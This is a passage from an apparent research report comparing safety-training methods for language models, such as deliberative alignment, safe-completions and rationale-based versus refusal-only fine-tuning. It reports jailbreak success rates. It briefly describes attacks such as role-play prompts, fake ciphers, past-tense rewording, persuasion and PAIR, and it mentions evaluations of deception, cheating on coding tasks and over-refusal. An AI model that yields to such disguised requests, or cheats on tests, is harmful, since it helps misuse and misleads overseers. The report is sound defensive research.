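- o1 had extensive training in reasoning before its safety training began, so it may be better at decoding a cipher or seeing through a fictional frame for reasons unrelated to safety.
- o1 trained on text that refers to OpenAI's policy, while GPT-4o had to infer the policy from examples.
- o1's safety training included reinforcement learning with a judge that had the policy. GPT-4o went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.
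- o1 thinks before it answers, and GPT-4o answers at once.

The comparisons with Claude and Gemini also involve other differences between developers' models, including pre-training data and company policy. Some of OpenAI's tests may also favour o1 slightly. On the difficult harmful requests, the automatic grader judges safety by OpenAI's own policy, which o1 learned in training.

GPT-4.5 serves as a rough control for model size. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and OpenAI trained it with new supervision techniques combined with methods similar to those used for GPT-4o. It still scored slightly below GPT-4o on StrongREJECT. More pre-training alone therefore did little for robustness to these attacks, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. GPT-4.5 and o1 still differ in reasoning training, policy text, judge and thinking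 time. Thinking time does seem to matter, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 did somewhat better with more of it.

Mowshowitz also objects that people designed the test jailbreaks against models without this kind of training. Attackers who study o1's reasoning might find new weaknesses. A result in OpenAI's system card supports the concern. On jailbreaks generated only against o3-mini, a smaller o-series model, o3-mini gave safe responses 26 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4o, 51 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 63 per cent for o1. On a different set, which covers risky advice such as attack planning, o3-mini gave safe responses 61 per cent of the time and GPT-4o only 40 per cent. A reasoning model can thus look much safer or much less safe than GPT-4o depending on which model the attackers practised on. An attack unseen in training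 can still suit a particular model's weaknesses, so a comparison of two training methods should try to attack both models equally hard.

### The safe-completions pair

OpenAI's next safety method kept the reasoning but changed how the model learns to use it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) begin *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with a failure of o3, which had been trained with deliberative alignment. They asked it for the same information about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance in two ways, only the second of which was worded to suggest bad intent. o3 answered the first question in full, treating it as a design calculation in its reasoning, and refused the second, quoting the policy in its reasoning. Training on rationales had not stopped the model from relying on surface wording, the weakness that supporters of rationales usually attribute to refusal-only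 training.

Yuan and colleagues call o3 "refusal-trained" because it learned either to comply or to refuse. Under this report's definitions, o3's training was rationale-based, since the training targets contained reasoning before the refusal. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare two goals for a reasoning model and do not test refusal-only training.

Safe-completion training begins like deliberative alignment, with a reasoning model that writes its responses with the policy in view. It offers the model three kinds of response. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

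r = h × s

where s is a safety score between 0 and 1 and h is a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as well as direct answers.

For example, a user might ask how car thieves operate (the scores here are invented). A step-by-step guide violates the policy, so s = 0 and the reward is 0 however useful the guide is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so s = 1, h = 0.1 and the reward is 0.1. An overview of widely known methods might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview, and more generally to avoid bare refusals when a more useful safe response exists.

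To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One model received refusal-oriented safety training and the other received safe-completion training, with the same architecture, pre-training data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. They gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, drew four responses to each prompt and scored them with an automatic grader. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, whose safety training differed in the same way but which also differed in architecture, data and general ability.

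| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal → safe-completion | Released pair: o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on malicious prompts, automatic grader | About the same | 10 points higher |
| Safety on dual-use prompts, automatic grader | Higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety, human reviewers | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness, human reviewers | 0.30 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.56 |
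| Responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe | 33% fewer | 50% fewer |

Dual-use prompts are requests with unclear intent that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Three to five human reviewers judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model wrote which.

On malicious prompts, someone who compared only o3 and GPT-5 could credit safe-completions with a 10-point gain, but that gain roughly vanishes in the controlled pair, where the other factors are equal. For illicit requests, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts, although Yuan and colleagues judge the extra failures to be less severe. They also suggest that stronger models learn the new method better. If so, part of the 10 points could come from an interaction between the method and GPT-5's greater ability, which a pair of smaller models would miss.

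The helpfulness results are more consistent across the two pairs. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, counting only safe responses. But the scale gives the lowest score to a bare refusal and two points to a reply that offers safety education, so replacing a bare refusal with an explained one is enough to gain a point. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

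The controlled pair can't isolate the effect of rationales either, because both models produce hidden reasoning before they answer. The safe-completion model's visible refusals do contain short reasons, but its reward, suggested alternatives and partial answers changed at the same time. Yuan and colleagues also describe the amount of safety training as equal without giving a unit, so the two models may have trained on different numbers of tokens.

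### Replacing five per cent of the training data

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, controlled the budget more strictly by training two models from the same starting point with the same amount of reinforcement learning compute. The baseline trained only on OpenAI's standard mixture of training data. For the other model, the researchers replaced 5 per cent of that mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for what they call beneficial traits, such as honesty, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction.

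A language model wrote the conversations from descriptions of fifteen traits and twelve subject areas, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks for a firmware update to brighten the status lights on 620 warehouse robots before important guests visit. A plan gets a higher reward if it uses the least risky workable option, limits any update to a few robots and states the remaining risk.

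Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 evaluations that other teams had built for other purposes, covering deception, cheating on coding tasks, harmful advice and similar problems. The model with the new data did better on 44 of them and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for multiple testing, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant. The model improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations built from real user data, but the average gain across those 16 was smaller, at 3.6 points.

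Because the new data replaced existing data, the model can't have improved simply by training for longer. The comparison also includes any harm from removing the old data. If the removed 5 per cent had been important for coding or science, the model's scores there should have fallen, but they rose by 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. It is not obvious why conversations about honesty should improve software engineering. Part of that gain could be chance variation between training runs, which the published error bars don't capture because they measure variation between test samples.

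Another experiment in the study comes closer to separating the effect of content from that of quantity. The researchers trained a third model on the same 5 per cent of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. Across ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the model with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on what the reward favoured, not just on seeing the scenarios. This control resembles the strict filler described earlier and shows that researchers can build one at a large scale, though they would need a different control to test safety rationales.

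Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the model had only learned to refuse more. Its refusal rate was 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline, and 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 per cent. On prompts that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so extra refusals can't account for the whole gain. However, this check drops every prompt that only one model refused, and those prompts may differ from the rest.

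The most direct evidence of transfer came from a model whose 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, and its gains extended to subjects outside health. On a test that gives a model impossible coding tasks and checks whether it cheats, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its 3.7-point gain on a general measure of misaligned answers was not significant.

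One of the study's tests did not match the models' training budgets. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the damage spread to other behaviour. On a set of alignment questions, the model with beneficial-trait training lost 0.07 points and the comparison model lost 0.46. But the comparison model had not gone through any of the reinforcement learning, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a large amount of ordinary training might have provided the same protection. Another test did compare the trait model with the compute-matched baseline. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.251 and the trait model's by 0.119. The evidence that the new data made the model harder to corrupt is therefore stronger for prompts than for fine-tuning.

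### What a fixed budget can settle

Comparing methods at a fixed compute budget tests whether a developer can get a safer model by using the same resources differently, and it can rule out extra compute as the explanation for a gain. It doesn't equalise everything else. Reinforcement learning has no written targets, so there are no supervised tokens to match, and long responses use more compute than short ones. Two runs with equal compute can therefore contain different numbers of responses and weight updates.

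Neither study includes a model trained on refusals without reasoning, so we can't tell how much of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from rationales. To find out, OpenAI could start from its helpful-only reasoning model and fine-tune two copies on the same harmful prompts, one with policy reasoning in the targets and one with only refusals. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning with the same judge. The result might still be hard to interpret, because the judge rewards safe answers and the refusal-trained copy could learn to reason about safety during reinforcement learning. The gap would then shrink even if the rationales had been useful at first. Testing the copies before reinforcement learning would avoid this problem, but those models would be unlike the ones OpenAI releases.

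## Same prompts, with more data and more samples for the refusal model

OpenAI's studies did not include a model trained on bare refusals. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, the conference version of their preprint, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained one on the same harmful prompts as a rationale-based model, with GPT-4o writing the targets for both. They used two data sizes and drew up to 128 answers to each test prompt. Training the refusal model on more prompts did not close the gap between the two models, but drawing more samples from it did on some attacks. This required a judge that a deployed model would not have.

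### Two arms with the same prompts

Both arms start from the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta pre-trained but did not teach to refuse. The harmful prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions with safety labels, and the harmless ones come from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The small training set has 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless prompts, and the large one has 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless prompts. Both arms train for three passes through the data with a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate.

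For the refusal arm, GPT-4o answered each harmful prompt directly, and its refusal became the target. For the rationale arm, GPT-4o was first instructed to break the problem into about six steps, comment on each step, score its safety between 0 and 1, and review the scores before answering. For a question about shoplifting from a jeweller's, the rationale covers the legal consequences and then the ethics. Unlike the policy text in deliberative alignment, these instructions do not specify how to handle fraud or weapons.

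Two models then filtered the rationales. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged whether each one followed the instructions, and Llama-Guard-3 checked that the response refused. The researchers kept only examples that passed both checks and removed the instructions before training. They do not report how many examples the filter rejected or whether they replaced them, so the rationale arm may have trained on somewhat fewer harmful prompts than the refusal arm.

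### Attack success at both data sizes

The tests use one set of plain harmful requests and four sets of disguised ones. Jailbreak Chat wraps a request in one of 50 popular role-play prompts. Self Cipher tells the model that the conversation is in a secret code and shows it examples of harmful answers, although the text stays in ordinary English. Past Tense asks how people used to do the harmful thing, and Persuasive Attack gives a respectable reason for asking, such as forensic research. The plain, Jailbreak Chat and Self Cipher sets have 200 prompts each, Past Tense has 100 and Persuasive Attack has 50. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent when each model gives one answer, always choosing the most probable next token.

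| Attack | Training set | 8B refusal-only | 8B rationale-based | 70B refusal-only | 70B rationale-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Small | 7.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Plain requests | Large | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | Small | 31.5 | 4.5 | 55.0 | 11.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | Large | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Self Cipher | Small | 50.0 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 18.5 |
| Self Cipher | Large | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
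| Past Tense | Small | 66.0 | 19.0 | 69.0 | 37.0 |
| Past Tense | Large | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasive Attack | Small | 84.0 | 72.0 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Persuasive Attack | Large | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

The rationale-based model has the lower rate in every row. On the large set, its average over the four disguised attacks is 45 points lower at 8B and 54 points lower at 70B. Similar experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B gave the same ranking with one exception. After training on the small set, the rationale-based Gemma answered 39 per cent of plain harmful requests, compared with 30.5 per cent for the refusal-trained Gemma.

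More data did not reliably help refusal training. Refusal-trained models of both sizes were more vulnerable to Jailbreak Chat after training on the large set than on the small one, and the 8B model was also more vulnerable to Self Cipher and Persuasive Attack. Among the disguised attacks, only Past Tense became clearly less effective at both model sizes. Part of the reason may be the mix of examples in the large set. Harmful prompts make up 14 per cent of it, compared with 24 per cent of the small set, and the 27,500 extra harmless examples teach the model to follow instructions, which jailbreaks exploit.

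### Few rationales against many refusals

The table also allows a comparison that Wang and colleagues do not discuss, between the 8B model trained on the small set with rationales and the 8B model trained on the large set with refusals. The refusal-trained model was trained on more than six times as many harmful prompts but does much worse. Its attack success rate is 45.5 per cent against 4.5 on Jailbreak Chat, 58 against 0.5 on Self Cipher, 50 against 19 on Past Tense, and 92 against 72 on Persuasive Attack. The last gap is ten prompts out of 50.

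The 70B results are less one-sided. The model trained on 800 rationales still does much better than the one trained on 5,000 refusals on two of the four disguises, Jailbreak Chat (11 against 70 per cent) and Self Cipher (18.5 against 94.5 per cent). The two models are close on the others, at 37 and 40 per cent on Past Tense and 64 and 72 per cent on Persuasive Attack, which are differences of three and four prompts. On plain requests the refusal-trained model does slightly better, at 1.5 against 4 per cent.

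The amount of text each arm was trained on depends on the length of the targets, which the paper does not report. The appendix to the preprint by Wang and colleagues includes full replies from the rationale-based model. A typical reply has roughly 1,000 tokens, made up of about 700 words of reasoning, some tags and scores, and a one-line refusal. Suppose the training targets were about as long, a bare refusal has 10 tokens, and a plain answer to a harmless prompt has 400.

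| Quantity | Small set with rationales | Large set with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 800 | 5,000 |
| Optimizer steps over three passes | about 155 | about 1,640 |
| Supervised tokens on harmful prompts, per pass | 800,000 | 50,000 |
| Supervised tokens on harmless prompts, per pass | 1 million | 12 million |

On these assumptions, the refusal-trained model had over ten times as many weight updates and almost seven times as much text in total, but only a sixteenth as much text about harmful requests. If GPT-4o's refusals averaged 50 tokens instead of 10, the rationale-based model would still have about three times as much of this text. The comparison therefore rules out several explanations for the rationale-based model's advantage, including more examples, more updates and more training text overall. But the advantage could still come from the amount of safety text, regardless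 of its content.

The same assumptions suggest another reason why extra data did little for refusal training. If the training software averaged the loss over tokens, refusals made up about 0.8 per cent of the loss on the small dataset and 0.4 per cent on the large one, so the larger dataset would have halved the weight on safety while adding prompts.

### Reasoning on the harmless examples

Wang and colleagues do not state explicitly whether GPT-4o also wrote reasoning for the harmless prompts in the rationale arm. They do mention that they did not apply their filter to the helpful samples, which suggests that GPT-4o did, since the remark would be odd if those samples had no reasoning to filter.

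The mathematics scores support the same conclusion. After training on the small set, the 8B refusal-trained model solved 8.3 per cent of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K benchmark, and the rationale-based model solved 66.9 per cent. At 70B the scores were 33.4 and 84.5 per cent. On tasks where worked steps matter less, the 8B rationale-based model did worse than the refusal-trained model, scoring 43.9 against 47.6 on HumanEval, a coding test, and 43.6 against 54.4 on a test of tool use. Training on worked answers would produce a gain concentrated in mathematics. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write out steps from the harmful examples alone and applied the habit to arithmetic, but three-quarters of its training examples would then have been teaching it to answer directly.

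If the harmless examples included reasoning, the two arms differ in more than their safety data. The rationale-based model had 2,500 extra examples of general problem-solving, which could have helped it see through a role-play or a false cipher even without rationales about harm. A third arm, trained on bare refusals for harmful prompts and reasoned answers for harmless ones, would separate the two effects. If the harmless examples included no reasoning, the tag that opens the reasoning section would occur only in replies to harmful prompts. The model could then learn to open that section only after recognising harm, so disguised requests might never trigger the reasoning.

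The results with the large set are some evidence that general reasoning does not fully explain the safety gap. With that set, the refusal-trained 8B model solved 63.1 per cent of the arithmetic problems and the rationale-based model solved 68.2 per cent, while at 70B the refusal-trained model was slightly ahead. Although the mathematics gap shrank, the safety gap did not, and on Jailbreak Chat it grew from 27 to 41.5 points at 8B.

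The study's evidence on over-refusal is weaker. The 8B rationale-based model answered 92 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 95 per cent for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 88 per cent for GPT-4o. The paper gives no score for the refusal model, so it cannot show whether rationales reduced or increased over-refusal relative to bare refusals. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained on reasoning with explicit safety rules still tend to refuse too much.

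### More samples for the refusal model

A rationale-based model generates about 1,000 tokens before the user sees any of its reply, while a refusal-trained model generates none. Best-of-N sampling is one way to offset this difference, because it lets the refusal-trained model try many times. Wang and colleagues sampled N answers to each test prompt at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and excluded the least likely tokens. They counted an attack as unsuccessful if Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled at least one of the N answers safe.

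If the model gives an unsafe answer to prompt i with probability uᵢ, and there are M prompts, the expected attack success rate is

ASR(N) = (1/M) × Σᵢ uᵢᴺ

A model that answers a disguised request harmfully 95 per cent of the time still gives at least one safe answer in most sets of 64. If a set counts as harmful only when every answer in it is harmful, the model's measured harmful rate on that prompt is 66 per cent with 8 samples, 3.8 per cent with 64 and 0.1 per cent with 128. The table shows the results on the large training set, in per cent, beside the results for the rationale-based model's single answer.

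| Attack | 8B refusal, N = 8 | 8B refusal, N = 64 | 8B rationale, one answer | 70B refusal, N = 8 | 70B refusal, N = 128 | 70B rationale, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 20.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| Self Cipher | 34.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Past Tense | 32.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
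| Persuasive Attack | 64.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 14.0 | 38.0 |

With 128 samples, the 70B refusal-trained model has an attack success rate of 17 per cent on Past Tense and 14 per cent on Persuasive Attack. The rationale-based model, answering once, has rates of 19 and 38 per cent. The difference on Past Tense is two prompts out of 100, which is a tie, but on Persuasive Attack the refusal-trained model has 7 successful attacks against it out of 50, compared with 19 for the rationale-based model. On Jailbreak Chat and Self Cipher, the refusal-trained model still does much worse.

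Refusal training with 128 samples "still lags significantly behind ours", according to the paper. This holds when the rationale-based model also gets several samples. The 70B version has a rate of 6 per cent on Past Tense and 12 on Persuasive Attack with eight samples, and 0 and 2 with 64. This is the right comparison for a developer who can sample repeatedly from either model, but it does not match compute, because each of the rationale-based model's samples also contains its reasoning. Testing whether thinking tokens explain the advantage requires comparing a single reasoned answer with several unreasoned ones.

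Even so, 128 samples far exceed an equal token budget. If a harmful answer runs to 400 tokens, two or three samples from the refusal-trained model use about as many tokens as one reply from the rationale-based model, and 128 samples use around fifty times as many. With eight samples, which use around three times as many, the refusal-trained model is still behind on all four disguised attacks at both sizes. More elaborate ways of using the tokens might not have helped either. *Saffron-1* (2025) reports that search methods that work well for mathematical reasoning did worse than plain best-of-N sampling on safety.

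The refusal-trained model also gets help that a token count doesn't capture. Llama-Guard-3-8B both selects the safe answer and scores the result, so its selection can't be wrong by the measure used. It is also given the undisguised request, so it doesn't have to identify the request behind the role-play or the past tense, which is the step the refusal-trained model fails. A deployed system would have only the disguised prompt.

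Information theory offers a way to estimate how much the judge contributes. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of log N − (N − 1)/N on how far choosing the best of N answers can shift a model's output distribution. For N = 128 the limit is about 5.6 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the real shift can be much smaller, and in its example never exceeds one bit. With a judge that only labels answers safe or unsafe, the shift on a prompt with unsafe probability u is

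D = uᴺ log(uᴺ / u) + (1 − uᴺ) log((1 − uᴺ) / (1 − u))

When u is 0.5, the judge can't contribute more than one bit, as in that example. When u is 0.95 and N is 128, it contributes 4.3 bits. The judge therefore contributes most on prompts the model was least likely to refuse by itself.

### The latent-knowledge argument

Wang and colleagues use best-of-N sampling mainly to diagnose refusal training, and secondarily as a baseline for their own method. They observe that a refusal-trained model handles plain requests well after only 800 harmful examples, and conclude that it has learned to refuse. Across their 8B models, taking the best of 128 samples instead of a single answer cut the attack success rate on disguised requests by an average of 60 per cent, and brought it below 10 per cent on Jailbreak Chat and Self Cipher. Because bare refusals teach almost nothing about ciphers or persuasion,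 they attribute the ability to recognise disguised requests to pre-training.

To find the reason, they project the activity of a middle layer onto two dimensions, where prompts that the model represents similarly lie close together. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests are grouped apart from harmless ones, but disguised requests mix with the harmless group. In the rationale-trained model, nearly all the attacks separate from the harmless prompts and lie nearer to one another. They take this as evidence that refusal training leads the model to rely on superficial shortcuts.

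*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) supports this view of refusal training. It compares training on a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, and safety responses written for each prompt. Learning the fixed refusal looked like learning any other constant output rather than learning a response grounded in the prompt. The experiment varied whether the target depended on the prompt, which is not quite the same as whether it gave reasons, so refusals that merely mention what the user asked for might capture some of the benefit.

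Best-of-N sampling gives weaker support to the claim about knowledge. Because the measure needs only one safe answer, a model that refused 5% of the time at random, whether or not the prompt was harmful, would also score close to zero at N = 128. The encoded prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested show that a disguise alone can trigger refusals. A control would apply the same disguises to harmless requests and count how often at least one answer in 128 is a refusal, but the study reports no such figure. A safe label also does not always mean that the model refused, since the judge can pass an answer that is confused or off topic.

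*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt a probability of refusal and starts by assuming that most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If that were strictly true here, drawing more answers would change little, so the steep falls mean that the model had at least a modest chance of refusing many of the disguised prompts. It had almost no chance of refusing others. The 8B refusal-trained model gave no safe answer in 64 attempts to 16 of the 50 persuasive prompts. If it refused a given prompt one time in twenty, it would have only a 4 per cent chance of giving no safe answer in that many attempts. The model may still have the relevant knowledge for those prompts, but sampling doesn't show it.

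The pictures of internal representations could also have another explanation. Wang and colleagues included two models trained with methods that change internal representations directly, latent adversarial training (LAT) and representation rerouting (RR). Neither method uses rationales, yet both produced the same clean separation between attacks and harmless prompts. To compare attack success, they applied their rationale training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that both methods had started from. The table gives the rates in per cent and leaves out Self Cipher, where all four models scored zero.

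| Attack | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With rationales | With RR | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Past Tense | 21.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Persuasive Attack | 32.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Rationales are therefore one way to get better representations, but not the only one. The first column matters even more for the comparison with refusals, because Meta's released model, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, already resisted Jailbreak Chat and Self Cipher almost completely. The same attacks succeeded 45.5 and 58 per cent of the time against the refusal arm built from Llama 3.1 base. Meta's training used much more than a few thousand refusals, so the two are not directly comparable, but the refusal arm is clearly a weak example of what safety training without rationales can do. Adding rationales to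 the stronger model still cut the Past Tense success rate from 21 to 6 per cent, and it reduced Persuasive Attack successes by three out of 50.

### What the rationale has to contain

Wang and colleagues also tried teachers other than GPT-4o for the rationales, apparently on the large set. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as teacher, the 8B student had an attack success rate of 18 per cent on plain requests and 64 per cent on Past Tense. The model trained on GPT-4o's bare refusals had rates of 3.5 and 50 per cent, so poor rationales were worse than refusals on both tests. Longer instructions, which asked the teacher to consider ten matters including the user's intent, the law and cultural differences, brought the student's rates down to 2 and 34 per cent.

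The rationale-trained models could also use instructions given at test time. In the PAIR attack, GPT-4o-mini writes jailbreaks for one particular model and refines them over three rounds, and the model fails on a request if any of the roughly 60 attempts succeeds. The refusal-trained 70B model failed on 94 per cent of requests and the rationale-trained one on 58 per cent. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to pay attention to safety even in virtual situations. The refusal-trained model's failure rate fell to 84 per cent and the rationale-trained model's to 4 per cent. The researchers wrote the sentence after seeing which attacks succeeded, so the 4 per cent probably overstates how well the model would resist a new attacker.

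The most informative experiment removes parts of the rationale. On the small set, the 8B model trained only to reason in steps had a rate of 30 per cent on Jailbreak Chat, against 31.5 for the refusal-trained model. On Self Cipher, the rates were 2.5 and 50 per cent. Reasoning before answering was enough to defeat the false cipher but did almost nothing against the role-play in Jailbreak Chat. Adding comments and safety scores to each step lowered the Jailbreak Chat rate to 11 per cent, and also requiring a final check of the scores lowered it to 4.5.

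Sample replies to a role-play request for help with a violent protest show why. The model that only reasons in steps notes that the request is concerning, then complies because the role-play calls for it. The model with scores gives its own plan 0.0 for safety and still complies. Only the model with the final check refuses. The samples in the preprint by Wang and colleagues also show that the check can overrule the reasoning. When the steps contain only harmless advice, the lowest score is 0.9 and the rule requires a helpful answer, yet the model adds that the original request is unethical and refuses. That closing passage is almost the same in every sample, so a memorised routine may account for much of the model's resistance to role-play attacks. Each addition also made the rationale longer, and the ablation has no version with equally long extra text unrelated to safety.

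## Long, short, templated and absent reasoning on the same 1,000 prompts

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* varies the length of rationales much more widely than Wang and colleagues did. Researchers from Tsinghua University and Huawei fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts, with answers produced in six ways, from long rationales by DeepSeek-R1 to an empty thinking section followed by one fixed refusal. Of the five kinds of rationale, the longest gave the least protection, and rationales of about 150 tokens worked about as well as good ones of 400. The fixed refusal did poorly on three of the models but better than any rationale on the fourth.

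### Six kinds of target

The researchers put each of 200 questions from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, into 20 hand-written jailbreak templates, making 4,000 prompts. They produced an answer to every prompt in each of the six styles and discarded unsafe ones using ReasoningShield, a classifier that checks both the reasoning and the final answer. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining examples at random for each style. Every training set also included the same 100 harmless questions from XSTest, with reasoning and answers by DeepSeek-R1.

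| Target | Writer | Instructions to the writer | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rationale | DeepSeek-R1 | None | 566 |
| RealSafe rationale | DeepSeek-R1 | Watch for illegal or unethical risks while thinking, and refuse clearly if they are apparent | 435 |
| Improved rationale | DeepSeek-R1 | Refuse at once, even if the request is framed as fiction, look for no other way to help, and open the answer with "Sorry" | 397 |
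| Templated rationale | GPT-4o | Check the request against eight categories of harm, such as violence and privacy | 176 |
| Short rationale | GPT-4o | Consider safety, but keep the reasoning short and precise | 155 |
| Fixed refusal | None | Empty thinking section, then one stock sentence | 17 |

The RealSafe instructions come from an earlier project of that name. All six sets have 1,100 examples, so at the study's batch size of 48, each pass through the data takes about 23 weight updates. The comparison is row-matched and step-matched, but the default rationales have 33 times as many supervised tokens as the fixed refusals.

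The six sets draw on the same pool of prompts but may not contain the same 1,000. The researchers filtered and sampled each style separately, and the filter affected some styles more than others. The default rationales averaged 774 tokens before filtering and 566 afterwards, so the discarded ones were mostly long. The average length of the improved rationales barely changed, from 382 to 397 tokens. The default set also excluded prompts that drew an unsafe answer from DeepSeek-R1, which may have been the most useful ones to train on.

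### Attack success by model and target

Three of the four models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The fourth is Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The researchers tested the models on 50 harmful questions from a different public set, AdvBench. They asked each question plainly, then with a persuasive argument around it (the PAP attack), and then through PAIR, the iterative attack that Wang and colleagues also used. They used Llama-Guard-3 to judge the answers.

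The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over plain requests, PAP and PAIR. The last two columns, which the paper does not report, are calculated from its figures with equal weight for each model.

| Training target | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Qwen-32B | Average, computed | Average over-refusal, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 2.0 |
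| Default rationale | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| RealSafe rationale | 14.7 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Improved rationale | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Templated rationale | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| Short rationale | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Fixed refusal | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 4.8 |

The attack success rate did not fall as the targets got longer, as it would have if the amount of training text determined safety. The default rationales are the longest targets, and on average they did nine points worse than the fixed refusals. Improved rationales have two and a half times as many tokens as short ones and did about equally well.

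The average for the default rationales depends heavily on Qwen3-14B, where they achieved almost nothing and the fixed refusal worked almost perfectly. Across the other three models, default rationales average 35.1 per cent and fixed refusals 41.6 per cent. Default rationales were far better on the 7B model, level on the 8B model and slightly worse on the 32B model. The safer conclusion is therefore that 33 times as many supervised tokens brought no consistent advantage, rather than that long rationales are worse than none.

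The tests are also too small to rank the best targets. With 50 questions per attack, one answer moves a rate by 2 points and the average over the three attacks by 0.7. For a model with a rate of about 7 per cent, sampling error alone is roughly 4 points either way, and the true margin is wider because all three attacks reuse the same 50 questions. The paper also gives only one figure for each model and target, so it doesn't show how much results would vary if the training were repeated. The differences between improved, templated and short rationales are mostly small enough to be noise, but all three differ from the default rationales by far more than that.

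The comparison between default and improved rationales is the most informative about content. The same teacher wrote both, and the prompt pool, filter and number of updates were also the same. The improved rationales were 30 per cent shorter, yet the average attack success rate was seven times lower, which neither extra tokens nor a stronger teacher can explain. Because both targets are rationales, the comparison shows what a good rationale needs to contain, but not whether a model needs one at all.

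The relevant comparison is between the fixed refusals and the short rationales, which differ in several ways at once. The short rationales have nine times as many supervised tokens, bring GPT-4o's knowledge into the training data, vary from prompt to prompt, and teach the model to reason about safety before answering. The results fit the view that reasons matter, but they also fit a threshold effect, in which a model needs some minimum of varied text about harm and gains little from more.

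*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* suggests one reason why length beyond that minimum might add so little. It tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and had four classifiers vote on each answer. A simple classifier could predict fairly reliably whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first thinking token, and the outcome rarely changed after the first 20 per cent of the thinking. If a model decides that early, 400 tokens of reasoning would add little over 150.

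### Weak vacillation

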